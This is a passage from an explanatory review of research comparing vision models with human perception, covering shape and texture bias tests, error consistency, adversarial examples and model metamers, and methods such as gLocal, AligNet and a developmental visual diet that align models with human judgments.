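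Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different question, which is how much accuracy drops when a picture loses one kind of information. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid leaves many parts of an object whole but moves them around, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

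| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision Transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy in the 6 by 6 shuffle, but only a fifth when the texture was smoothed. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy from it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on *local shape*, meaning the contours of small parts.

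The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, though. By the researchers' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair. They disrupted shape with a smooth warp instead of a shuffle, and texture with a blur. To put both on one scale, they computed simple statistics of each picture and measured how well these separate the 16 categories:

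$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurs and warps that did similar damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blurs, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

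The blurring test isn't decisive either, because blurring also removes outlines. In one representative setting, it cut one measure of shape to 57% of its original value and another to 79%, so lost shape may explain some of the lost accuracy. Another weakness is that Jiang and colleagues fitted the damage scale to the same 800 photographs they used in the test, and allowed it up to 512 dimensions before the step that separates the categories. With so many dimensions, the original photographs will look more separable than they really are, and the measured damage may partly reflect how far an alteration moves a picture from its fitted position.

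### Cleaner pictures of shape and texture

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can even recognise the two cues in the original pictures. They asked 88 people to identify shapes in some pictures and textures in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often two people give the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. If people spread their answers evenly over 16 categories, a kappa of 0.29 means that two people agreed about a third of the time.

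This weakens the original result for people, since they can hardly choose a texture category they don't recognise. But the low agreement may partly result from people's preference for shape. Geirhos and colleagues found that people struggle to ignore shape even when they try, so a texture that would be easy to name on its own may be hard to name on the body of a cat.

In their own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues present shape and texture in separate pictures. Ten of its categories have distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten have distinctive textures, such as strawberries. Kappa rises to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The researchers also replaced the count of correct answers with a score based on rank:

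$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's full list of guesses for picture *i*. If the correct label comes first, second and tenth in three pictures, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.53. Because shape and texture each get their own score, a network that recognises neither can no longer look good.

By this method, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, whereas the original pictures give the network a texture preference of 0.77. The two figures are compatible because a picture with only one cue can't show which cue wins in a conflict. The new figure also depends on the choice of categories, because a network will seem to prefer shape if the ten shape categories happen to be easier for it than the ten texture categories.

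### What survives of the original claim

Part of Burgert and colleagues' argument is that CNNs have no *inherent* texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues didn't claim that they do. The 2018 paper had already traced the bias to ImageNet and reversed it by changing the training pictures. The large difference between the two versions of ResNet-50 in the shuffling test also shows how much depends on training.

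The claim that these networks rely more on texture than on any kind of shape is now doubtful. The shuffling test suggests they depend on the contours of small parts, and nobody has yet found a way to remove texture and shape in equal amounts.

The evidence that these networks differ from people is stronger. Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%, and this comparison is fair because both saw the same altered pictures. When shape and texture conflicted, older networks also classified images by texture much more often than people did, although the textured backgrounds and unclear textures probably exaggerated the gap.

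### Local outlines and the arrangement of parts

A network that recognises a cat by the contour of its ear is using shape, but it may not register where the ear is in relation to the rest of the cat. The shuffling test can't show whether a network perceives such arrangements. People can see how parts are arranged, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, because they don't need the arrangement to recognise most photographs.

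Doshi and colleagues built a test in which a model can tell two pictures apart only by how their pieces are arranged. They used an image generator to make *visual anagrams*, pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. In one order the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. A model earns a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. A model that considered only the pieces would give both pictures the same answer, so it could get half the pictures right and still score zero. Guessing among the nine possible animals would earn a point on about 1% of pairs.

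ResNet-50 scored 17%. The best models, which came close to the human score, were vision transformers trained on pictures with text or on pictures without labels. ImageNet accuracy doesn't explain the difference. An ordinary classifier and a SigLIP model of the same size both label about 75% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the classifier scored 24% on the anagrams and SigLIP 78%.

Shape bias and the anagram score correlated at 0.64 across the 86 models, so the two measures overlap only partly. Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. So did *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Kim and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised shape preference on the original pictures without making networks more sensitive to shape. These methods seem to make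 networks ignore texture without teaching them how parts fit together.

Some of the low scores may come from the style of the pictures. The anagrams look like paintings, which are probably more familiar to a model trained on pictures from across the web than to one trained on ImageNet photographs. But a comparison of embeddings suggests that the models also differ in how they process arrangement. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces remained more similar than two pictures of the same animal, up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, an image-text model that also scored 78%, sharing the same pieces no longer affected similarity by the last layer.

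Doshi and colleagues also limited which parts of a picture DINOv2 could combine. When they let each small patch draw only on patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, especially when they applied this limit in the middle layers. Blocking those nearby connections and keeping the distant ones had little effect. DINOv2 therefore depends on relations between distant parts of the picture to solve the anagrams.

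### How CLIP's shape bias changes during training

A model can become more like people in its preference for shape while becoming less like them in other ways. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open version of CLIP through 65 passes over its training data. At each stage, they tested whether its embedding of each cue-conflict picture was closer to a text naming the shape or to one naming the texture. The model strongly favoured texture early in training, but this preference gradually weakened.

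They also compared the model with people's ratings of the quality of damaged pictures, such as ones with added noise. They measured how similar the model's embeddings of the original and damaged pictures were, and correlated these similarities with the ratings. The correlation peaked early in training and then declined, closely following the texture bias (r = 0.85 between the two curves). Meanwhile, the model became better at classifying pictures and lost less accuracy when they were noisy.

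Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that CLIP first learns fine visual detail and later shifts to more abstract shapes. This would explain both trends, since a model that ignores noise can recognise a cat in a noisy picture but, unlike a person, is likely to struggle to judge how bad the noise looks. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and any two curves that mostly fall over the same period will correlate strongly. The early texture bias is also hard to interpret, because the model had to choose one of the two texts even when it recognised almost nothing.

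## Errors and inputs that separate vision models from people

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. If a person and a network each recognise 80 out of 100 distorted photographs, but the person mostly fails on the blurred ones and the network on the noisy ones, they probably don't recognise things in the same way.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called *error consistency* to detect such differences. It uses only whether each observer was right or wrong on each picture. Two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors were unrelated would both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

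$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which compares this with the share actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For two observers who are both 80% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. With 100 pictures, kappa then depends on how many of their 20 errors they share:

| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
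|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a simple way to interpret kappa when two observers are equally accurate. If one observer copied half of the other's answers and answered the rest independently, we would expect a kappa of 0.50.

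Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If a person is 70% accurate and a network 90%, kappa can't exceed 0.41, even if the network fails only on pictures that the person also gets wrong. A network that makes no errors always scores zero. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. When they reanalysed earlier results, the gap between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models weren't statistically significant.

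Error consistency also doesn't measure which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes the same cat for a truck, this counts as agreement. Two people who recognise things in exactly the same way would have a kappa near zero if their only errors were random slips. A model's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score between people.

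### Accurate models with unfamiliar errors

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the cue-conflict pictures. Kappa averaged 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. These pictures exaggerate the gap because an answer counts as right only if it matches the shape, so a network that goes by texture is wrong most of the time, and its low accuracy limits kappa. But the networks' agreement with people was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no competing texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people did.

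A larger comparison followed in Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. It became the *model-vs-human* benchmark, with 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or rotated photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. These are the results for some of the 52 models, with average human scores from Wolff and colleagues:

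| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| CLIP | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1, trained on 14 million pictures | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SimCLR | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model and far more accurate than people, but its errors resembled human errors less than an ordinary ResNet-50's did. Its higher accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain this. An observer who is 83% accurate could reach a kappa of up to about 0.69 with one who is 72% accurate, although the limit may be lower for particular distortions.

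On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate models didn't make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred pictures), accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. People were more accurate than the models on these five, so part of the rise in consistency may come from models approaching human accuracy, which raises the highest kappa they can reach.

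Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures, much as a network might learn to detect snow instead of wolves. On line drawings, kappa was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet, and only 0.10 between ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained on repainted ImageNet pictures. But the difference almost disappeared on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67), so the training pictures don't always matter more than the design.

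### Agreement as pictures become harder

The benchmark averages over distortions that may not be equally difficult. Halving a picture's contrast hardly troubles people, while heavy blur can make it unrecognisable. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put 14 of the 17 sets on a common scale, based on how much each distortion reduces human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy $a$ to $l = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 100%, and then computed

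$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{normal}}}{s_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $\bar{l}$ is the average across people and $s_{\text{normal}}$ is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. For those pictures, the average was 2.14, or about 89% accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that cuts everyone's accuracy to 70% therefore scores (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28 ≈ −4.6, whether it is blur, noise or low contrast.

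A statistical model sorted the distortions into four groups by these scores. The easiest group was close to normal viewing. The researchers call the next two *near* and *far*. In the hardest group, people did no better than guessing. The researchers left it out of the ranking because people's answers didn't agree with one another, so there was no shared pattern for a model to match.

They then compared 31 models with people, combining error consistency with a measure of how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong category. They divided each model's score by the score for pairs of people. In the near group, image-text models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. In the far group, image-text models and vision transformers agreed with people about equally, and convolutional networks agreed less. Under strong blur and noise, the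 convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. In the near group, when both were wrong, some models chose the same wrong category as people almost as often as people did with each other, but no model's overall agreement with people came close to the agreement between people.

These rankings may partly reflect differences in accuracy. Vision transformers are often more accurate than people on mildly distorted pictures, while convolutional networks can be much less accurate on badly distorted ones. Both mismatches limit how high kappa can be. Dividing by human agreement doesn't correct for this, because two people usually have similar accuracies. Comparing models and people only where their accuracies match would show how much of the pattern remains.

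The families differ in training as well as design, since the image-text models learned from far more pictures than most of the others. The researchers also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the vision transformers. Design probably still plays some role, because image-text models with a convolutional image network also agreed with people more in the near group than in the far group.

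### What blurring the pictures reveals

Part of the gap seems to arise before recognition begins. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen, the image generator with a nearly perfect shape bias, shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it. Shrinking, like blurring, removes fine detail. This is called *low-pass filtering* because it keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes rapid ones.

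They tested whether losing this detail would make an ordinary image-text model more human-like. They gave a large open version of CLIP blurred or shrunken versions of the benchmark pictures, without retraining it, and compared its answers with those of people who had seen the original versions:

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.78 | 0.28 |
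| CLIP, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| People | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people. It also helped most of the other models tested, but beyond a certain point, more blur made their errors less human-like again.

The researchers' explanation is that people don't receive all the detail in a picture either. The eye's optics blur it, and the early stages of vision filter it further, especially when people see the picture only briefly. To test this, they took a filter from older measurements of how well people detect stripes of different widths. The filter raised the model's error consistency to 0.365, almost as high as with the best blur. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the filter didn't come from the benchmark. Another filter scored 0.38, but they fitted and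 tested it on the same benchmark pictures.

Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, which could raise kappa by itself. On average, the original accuracy gap seems too small to explain the gain, since observers with accuracies of 78% and 72% could still reach a kappa of 0.84. The gap might matter more for individual distortions. A useful control would reduce the model's accuracy by the same amount in another way, such as by removing coarse detail instead of fine detail.

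The benchmark therefore seems to measure the whole process from picture to answer, including how much detail the observer receives. Someone who takes off their glasses will make different mistakes, but their concept of a cat stays the same. Blurring CLIP's input also leaves the network and its learned categories unchanged, yet it changes the score more than switching to many other models would.

The highest possible error consistency also falls to zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. Wolff and colleagues calculated that it peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of about 67%. A model could therefore score badly because it recognises cats that people miss when they see an image for only a fifth of a second, even if people given more time would agree with the model.

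### Adversarial examples and model metamers

Researchers can also construct pictures that a model and a person treat differently. An *adversarial example* is a picture changed slightly so that a model gives a different answer, even though the picture looks the same to people. For instance, a network might confidently label an altered photograph of an apple "toaster".

Changes too small to see can make a network mislabel a picture because the network combines a very large number of values. A typical input picture consists of about 150,000 numbers. If each one changes only slightly, but every change raises the score for "toaster" a little, the combined effect can be large. Random noise of the same strength usually has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Pictures altered to fool one network, called adversarial examples, often fool others too, so they probably depend on patterns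 that many networks use and people don't.

Model metamers reveal the opposite kind of difference. *MAME*, which presents a method for finding metamers with human feedback, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. They exist because a network discards information as it processes a picture. For example, a stage that kept only the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels couldn't distinguish values of 2 and 8 from values of 5 and 5. Researchers can therefore look for a second picture that produces nearly the same activity as a photograph at a chosen layer. All the later layers will then treat the two almost identically.

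A model metamer is a picture that a model treats as equivalent to another picture, such as a photograph of a cat. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that people often can't recognise metamers, so a person may see no cat in the model's equivalent of the cat photograph. Models can therefore ignore differences that are obvious to people, as well as being sensitive to differences that people ignore, as adversarial examples show.

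### Different concepts or different eyes?

Both kinds of picture suggest that the model's concept is different from people's. A concept also has to cover things that nobody has come across yet. If a network's category "cat" includes patterns in which no person sees a cat, it isn't the human category, however well the two agree on ordinary photographs. This is also why adversarial pictures are relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

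One reply is that the pictures show a difference in senses rather than in concepts. People also have metamers, which are physically different stimuli that look the same to them. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, although an instrument can easily tell them apart. This happens because of the eye's receptors and isn't evidence about what people mean by "banana". Similarly, a network that receives exact pixel values may respond to changes that human vision would filter out.

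Work by Stanislav Fort and colleagues gives this reply some support. They trained classifiers on several copies of each picture at different resolutions, stacked together, and required the answer to stay the same across them. People could interpret the changes that still fooled these classifiers. When a "cloud" was turned into a "mountain", the picture gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. An "elephant" became a "dinosaur" by turning green and growing spikes. In both cases, the changes also made the picture look more like the new category to people.

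The way a network receives pictures can bring its categories closer to human ones, even when the training photographs are ordinary. But a few interpretable changes don't show that the categories now match. One search found those changes, and a stronger search might still find small, meaningless ones that fool the classifier, because a defence can make harmful changes harder to find without removing them.

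Another reply is that researchers construct these pictures around the model's weaknesses, so the comparison favours people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how misleading this can be. Ullman and colleagues cropped pictures or reduced their resolution step by step until most people could no longer recognise them, then measured how much recognition fell at the last step. It fell by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms, and the researchers concluded that people rely on features the algorithms don't use. But when other researchers selected the crops using a machine's failures, a neural network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one. Some of the original difference therefore came from choosing pictures at the point where people fail.

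If researchers could examine a person's visual system as closely as they can examine a network, they might find equally strange pictures that fool people. Adversarial examples therefore aren't good evidence that only networks have unreliable concepts. Even if such pictures exist, people and networks might not have the same concepts, because each could fail on different pictures.

Differences in the senses explain adversarial examples better than they explain metamers. An adversarial change may be too fine for people to see, but people can easily see that an unrecognisable metamer doesn't look like a cat. The network receives the information that distinguishes the metamer from the photograph, but discards it at a later stage. Training on photographs does little to make the network keep that information if the photographs never contain such patterns. Its category can therefore match the human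 one on its training images but include almost anything outside them.

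## Training methods that bring models closer to human concepts

Since ordinary photographs leave so much of a category open, models can also be trained on human judgments, but this can erase much of what they had already learned. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear transform of model embeddings to the THINGS odd-one-out choices, as in the 2022 study described earlier. For one version of CLIP, this raised odd-one-out accuracy from 46.71% to 60.13%. But when the transformed embeddings were used to learn new categories from five examples each, average accuracy fell from 67.71% to 47.62%.

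The naive transform loses fine distinctions because the human choices rarely depend on them. THINGS triplets combine random objects, so people mostly choose by broad differences, such as animal versus vehicle, and hardly ever by the difference between two breeds of cat. The penalty on large entries in the transform then pushes every entry towards zero unless it helps predict the human choices. If one number in an embedding separates animals from vehicles and another separates tabby from Siamese cats, the fit keeps the first and shrinks the second until the two breeds have almost the same embedding. In CLIP, only 12.2% of ImageNet pictures kept their nearest neighbour after the naive transform.

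### Keeping local neighbourhoods with gLocal

Muttenthaler and colleagues' solution, *gLocal*, fits the human choices while keeping each picture's neighbours close to it. It looks for the transform that minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda\|W - cI\|^2$$

The global part fits human choices in the same way as the learned linear transform described earlier. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. In the last term, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged, and $c$ is the average of the entries on $W$'s diagonal. Where the human choices don't constrain the transform, this term pulls it towards a uniform rescaling instead of towards zero.

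For the local part, gLocal turns the similarities between picture *i* and all the other pictures into probabilities, both before and after the transform:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} q^{\text{before}}_{ij}\log q^{\text{after}}_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two pictures and $m$ is the number of pictures. The pictures come from ImageNet and need no human judgments. Suppose a tabby's probabilities are 0.7 for a Siamese cat, 0.2 for a raccoon and 0.1 for a lorry. The tabby contributes 0.80 to the sum if the transform preserves these probabilities, and 0.99 if it changes them to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When $\tau$ is small, nearly all the probability belongs to the closest pictures, so the transform can move distant groups around freely as long as they don't become neighbours.

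These are the results for the same version of CLIP:

| | Original | Naive transform | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Learning categories from five examples each | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Anomaly detection means spotting pictures that don't belong to a given class, and its score is the probability that a picture from outside the class looks more unusual than one from inside it. gLocal matched people almost exactly as well as the naive transform did, but it preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3% of pictures and improved performance on both other tasks.

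The gains were largest where broad categories mattered. With five examples of each of 13 very general categories, accuracy rose from 65.34% to 71.94%, while on a set of textures it rose only from 62.84% to 63.27%. Two versions of CLIP trained on different data got slightly worse on textures. Classifiers trained on ImageNet also improved on the general categories but hardly at all on other few-shot tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that gLocal works only if the representation already contains the concepts people use to organise objects, because a linear transform can't add them.

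### How AligNet spreads human judgments over more pictures

*AligNet*, published in *Nature* in 2025, changes the network itself. The 4.7 million THINGS choices cover only 1,854 photographs, which may be too few for this. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned networks directly on these choices, the networks almost always became worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example each. They also matched human choices on THINGS less well than networks fine-tuned with AligNet, which suggests that they had learned details peculiar to those photographs.

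AligNet therefore uses the human choices to adjust one model, the *teacher*, which then supplies judgments about many more pictures. The teacher is a large version of SigLIP with a linear transform fitted to THINGS. The fit uses VICE's estimate of how likely people are to choose each option, not just the answer each person gave, so a triplet on which people split 60 to 40 affects the transform differently from one on which they all agree. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.24% to 61.70%.

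To produce new triplets, the researchers next computed the teacher's embeddings for about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, grouped them with k-means, and drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Random triplets gave consistently worse results in learning from one example. Using ImageNet's labels instead of the clusters made almost no difference.

The researchers then fine-tuned other networks, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's similarities. For each triplet, they turned the three pairwise similarities into probabilities and minimised

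$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^{\text{teacher}}\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}}{p^{\text{student}}} + \lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

with the first term averaged over many triplets. It is zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, so that fine-tuning doesn't erase what the student had already learned.

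### Results at different levels of abstraction

To test the students, the researchers collected *Levels*, the dataset that showed how poorly classifiers relate their categories. Besides the triplets described earlier, with three different categories (coarse) or two pictures from one category and one from another (boundary), it has fine triplets, which contain three pictures from one category. As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned students on judgments from the same teacher without its human-fitted transform. These are the results for two of the students:

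| Student and type of triplet | Original | Teacher without human choices | AligNet | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, coarse | 35.45% | 57.75% | 68.60% | 61.92% |
| ViT-L, fine | 40.75% | 57.47% | 59.51% | 65.92% |
| ViT-L, boundary | 93.67% | 93.18% | 94.24% | 89.21% |
| DINOv2, coarse | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% | 61.92% |
| DINOv2, fine | 57.72% | 55.31% | 62.24% | 65.92% |
| DINOv2, boundary | 89.74% | 88.46% | 93.45% | 89.21% |

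AligNet helped most on the coarse triplets, where it brought all seven students to between 65.70% and 68.60%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 that accepts images, matched 61.3% of people's choices on these triplets. Six of the seven students also improved on the fine triplets, which is more surprising because THINGS contains little information about differences within a category. The first DINO, which had started highest on the fine triplets, stayed at 62.92%.

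The student models score higher than a single person on coarse and boundary triplets, but this doesn't make them more human than people. Five people answered each triplet. A model's score is how often it matches the majority answer, and a single person's score is how often they match the majority of the other four. A person sometimes makes a mistake or has an unusual opinion, whereas a model can learn to predict the typical answer.

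For ViT-L, about two thirds of the gain on coarse triplets appeared even when the teacher had no human choices. A classifier that had learned almost nothing about how its categories relate could evidently learn much of this from any well-organised model. DINOv2, however, got eight points worse with the teacher without human choices and eleven points better with the adjusted teacher, so its whole improvement depended on the human data.

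AligNet also brought the students' uncertainty closer to people's. People took a median of 3.25 seconds on coarse triplets and 2.04 seconds on boundary triplets, and they tended to take longer on triplets they disagreed about. For coarse triplets, the original networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to these response times, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After AligNet, the correlations were about 0.5 according to the main text, but closer to 0.4 according to the supplement.

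### Learning from one example and unfamiliar subtypes

AligNet improved learning from a single example per class in 32 of 40 combinations of four networks and ten sets of pictures. On pictures of pet breeds, it raised DINOv2's accuracy to 2.7 times its previous level. With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for the smallest of three classifiers, 6.3 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest.

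The Max Planck Society's press release about AligNet, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), claims that the models lost no performance. That is too strong, since eight of the 40 cases showed no improvement and the SigLIP models got slightly worse on damaged pictures and artistic renditions. The 93.5% improvement it highlights is ViT-L's relative gain on coarse triplets, from 35.45% to 68.60%. DINOv2's relative gain on the same triplets was about 19.5%.

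The researchers used BREEDS to test how a change in inputs affected the networks' accuracy. Its training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same category, so a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles as dogs. AligNet improved every network on all four BREEDS tests. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

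BREEDS is a less demanding test of AligNet than it seems, because its pictures and AligNet's triplets both come from ImageNet. Fine-tuning may have moved poodles closer to Dalmatians before anyone trained the classifier on top. A network trained from random weights on AligNet alone did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four tests, which fits this explanation. AligNet supplies the broad organisation, but a network still needs other training for detail. When learning ImageNet from one example per class, the network trained only on AligNet reached about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size.

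### Judgments of appearance and maps of important regions

THINGS choices mainly compare kinds of object, so they give little information about how two pictures of the same kind differ. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir, Sundaram and colleagues, 2023) uses judgments about these differences. People saw a picture and two computer-generated variations of it, and picked the variation that looked more like the original. Their answers depend on things such as pose, layout and colour.

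In a 2024 study, Sundaram and colleagues tested whether training on these judgments makes vision models more useful in general. The training helped with counting objects, estimating depth, dividing a picture into its parts and finding other pictures of the same object, but it tended to reduce accuracy in classifying natural photographs. This makes sense, because counting objects requires knowing where they are, whereas a classifier has to recognize a cat wherever it sits. gLocal and AligNet, which use judgments about kinds, helped most with broad categories. The effect of training on human judgments therefore depends on the type of judgment and the task.

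Another approach uses human data about where to look. In 2022, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the image regions people consider important, as mapped by ClickMe, with the regions that most affected the answers of 84 networks. They found that the most accurate networks were becoming less like people in the regions they relied on.

Their *harmonizer* trains the network as usual but also penalizes differences between the network's map and the human one. Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that networks trained to imitate human explanations adopted human strategies and also became more accurate. The trade-off therefore reflects how researchers had been training networks, not a limit on what networks can do.

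It is less clear that the harmonizer brings a network's concepts closer to human ones. In the study by Demircan and colleagues, a better match to ClickMe was correlated with worse predictions of how people learn, but this doesn't show that harmonizing a network would make its predictions worse. Testing the same network on THINGS before and after harmonizing would answer the question more directly.

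### Training on a baby's view of the world

Some methods use no human judgments about the pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) changes the network's input, as the multi-resolution classifiers in the previous section do. Newborns see blurred, faint and almost colourless images, and their vision improves over years. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and degraded the training pictures to match. In one version, each pass through the training data represented two months of life.

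Blur and loss of colour are simple to imitate. For contrast, the program splits a picture into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{\beta\,P_{\max}\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the picture's strongest pattern. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strict the threshold is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. Strong patterns tend to carry an object's overall structure and weak ones its texture, so the network's input at early simulated ages is mostly structure.

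Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on EcoSet with three settings of this "diet", and tested every version on normal pictures:

| Training | Accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 62.99% | 0.34 |
| Diet, setting that favours accuracy | 65.03% | 0.70 |
| Diet, balanced setting | about 58.7% | 0.83 |
| Diet, setting that favours shape | – | 0.90 |

The last figure is close to the adult score of 0.96. Lu and colleagues call it the strongest reliance on shape reported so far, although Imagen scored 0.99 in the comparison by Wolff and colleagues. Raising the shape bias above about 0.70 lowered accuracy.

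Networks can gain shape bias just by ignoring texture, so a harder test is more informative. Lu and colleagues used pictures of scenes whose elements together form the outline of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet named the hidden shape in 8.71% of them, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures in 14.32%, and the version with the strongest diet in 36.21%. That version still missed most of the shapes, but it had evidently learned something about arrangement that training on repainted pictures doesn't provide.

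Contrast mattered more than blur, which earlier work had focused on. With the balanced setting, developing contrast alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, while developing sharpness alone produced 0.41. All three changes together produced 0.85. The order also mattered, since a network shown the same levels of degradation in a random order chose the shape less often than one that followed the human sequence.

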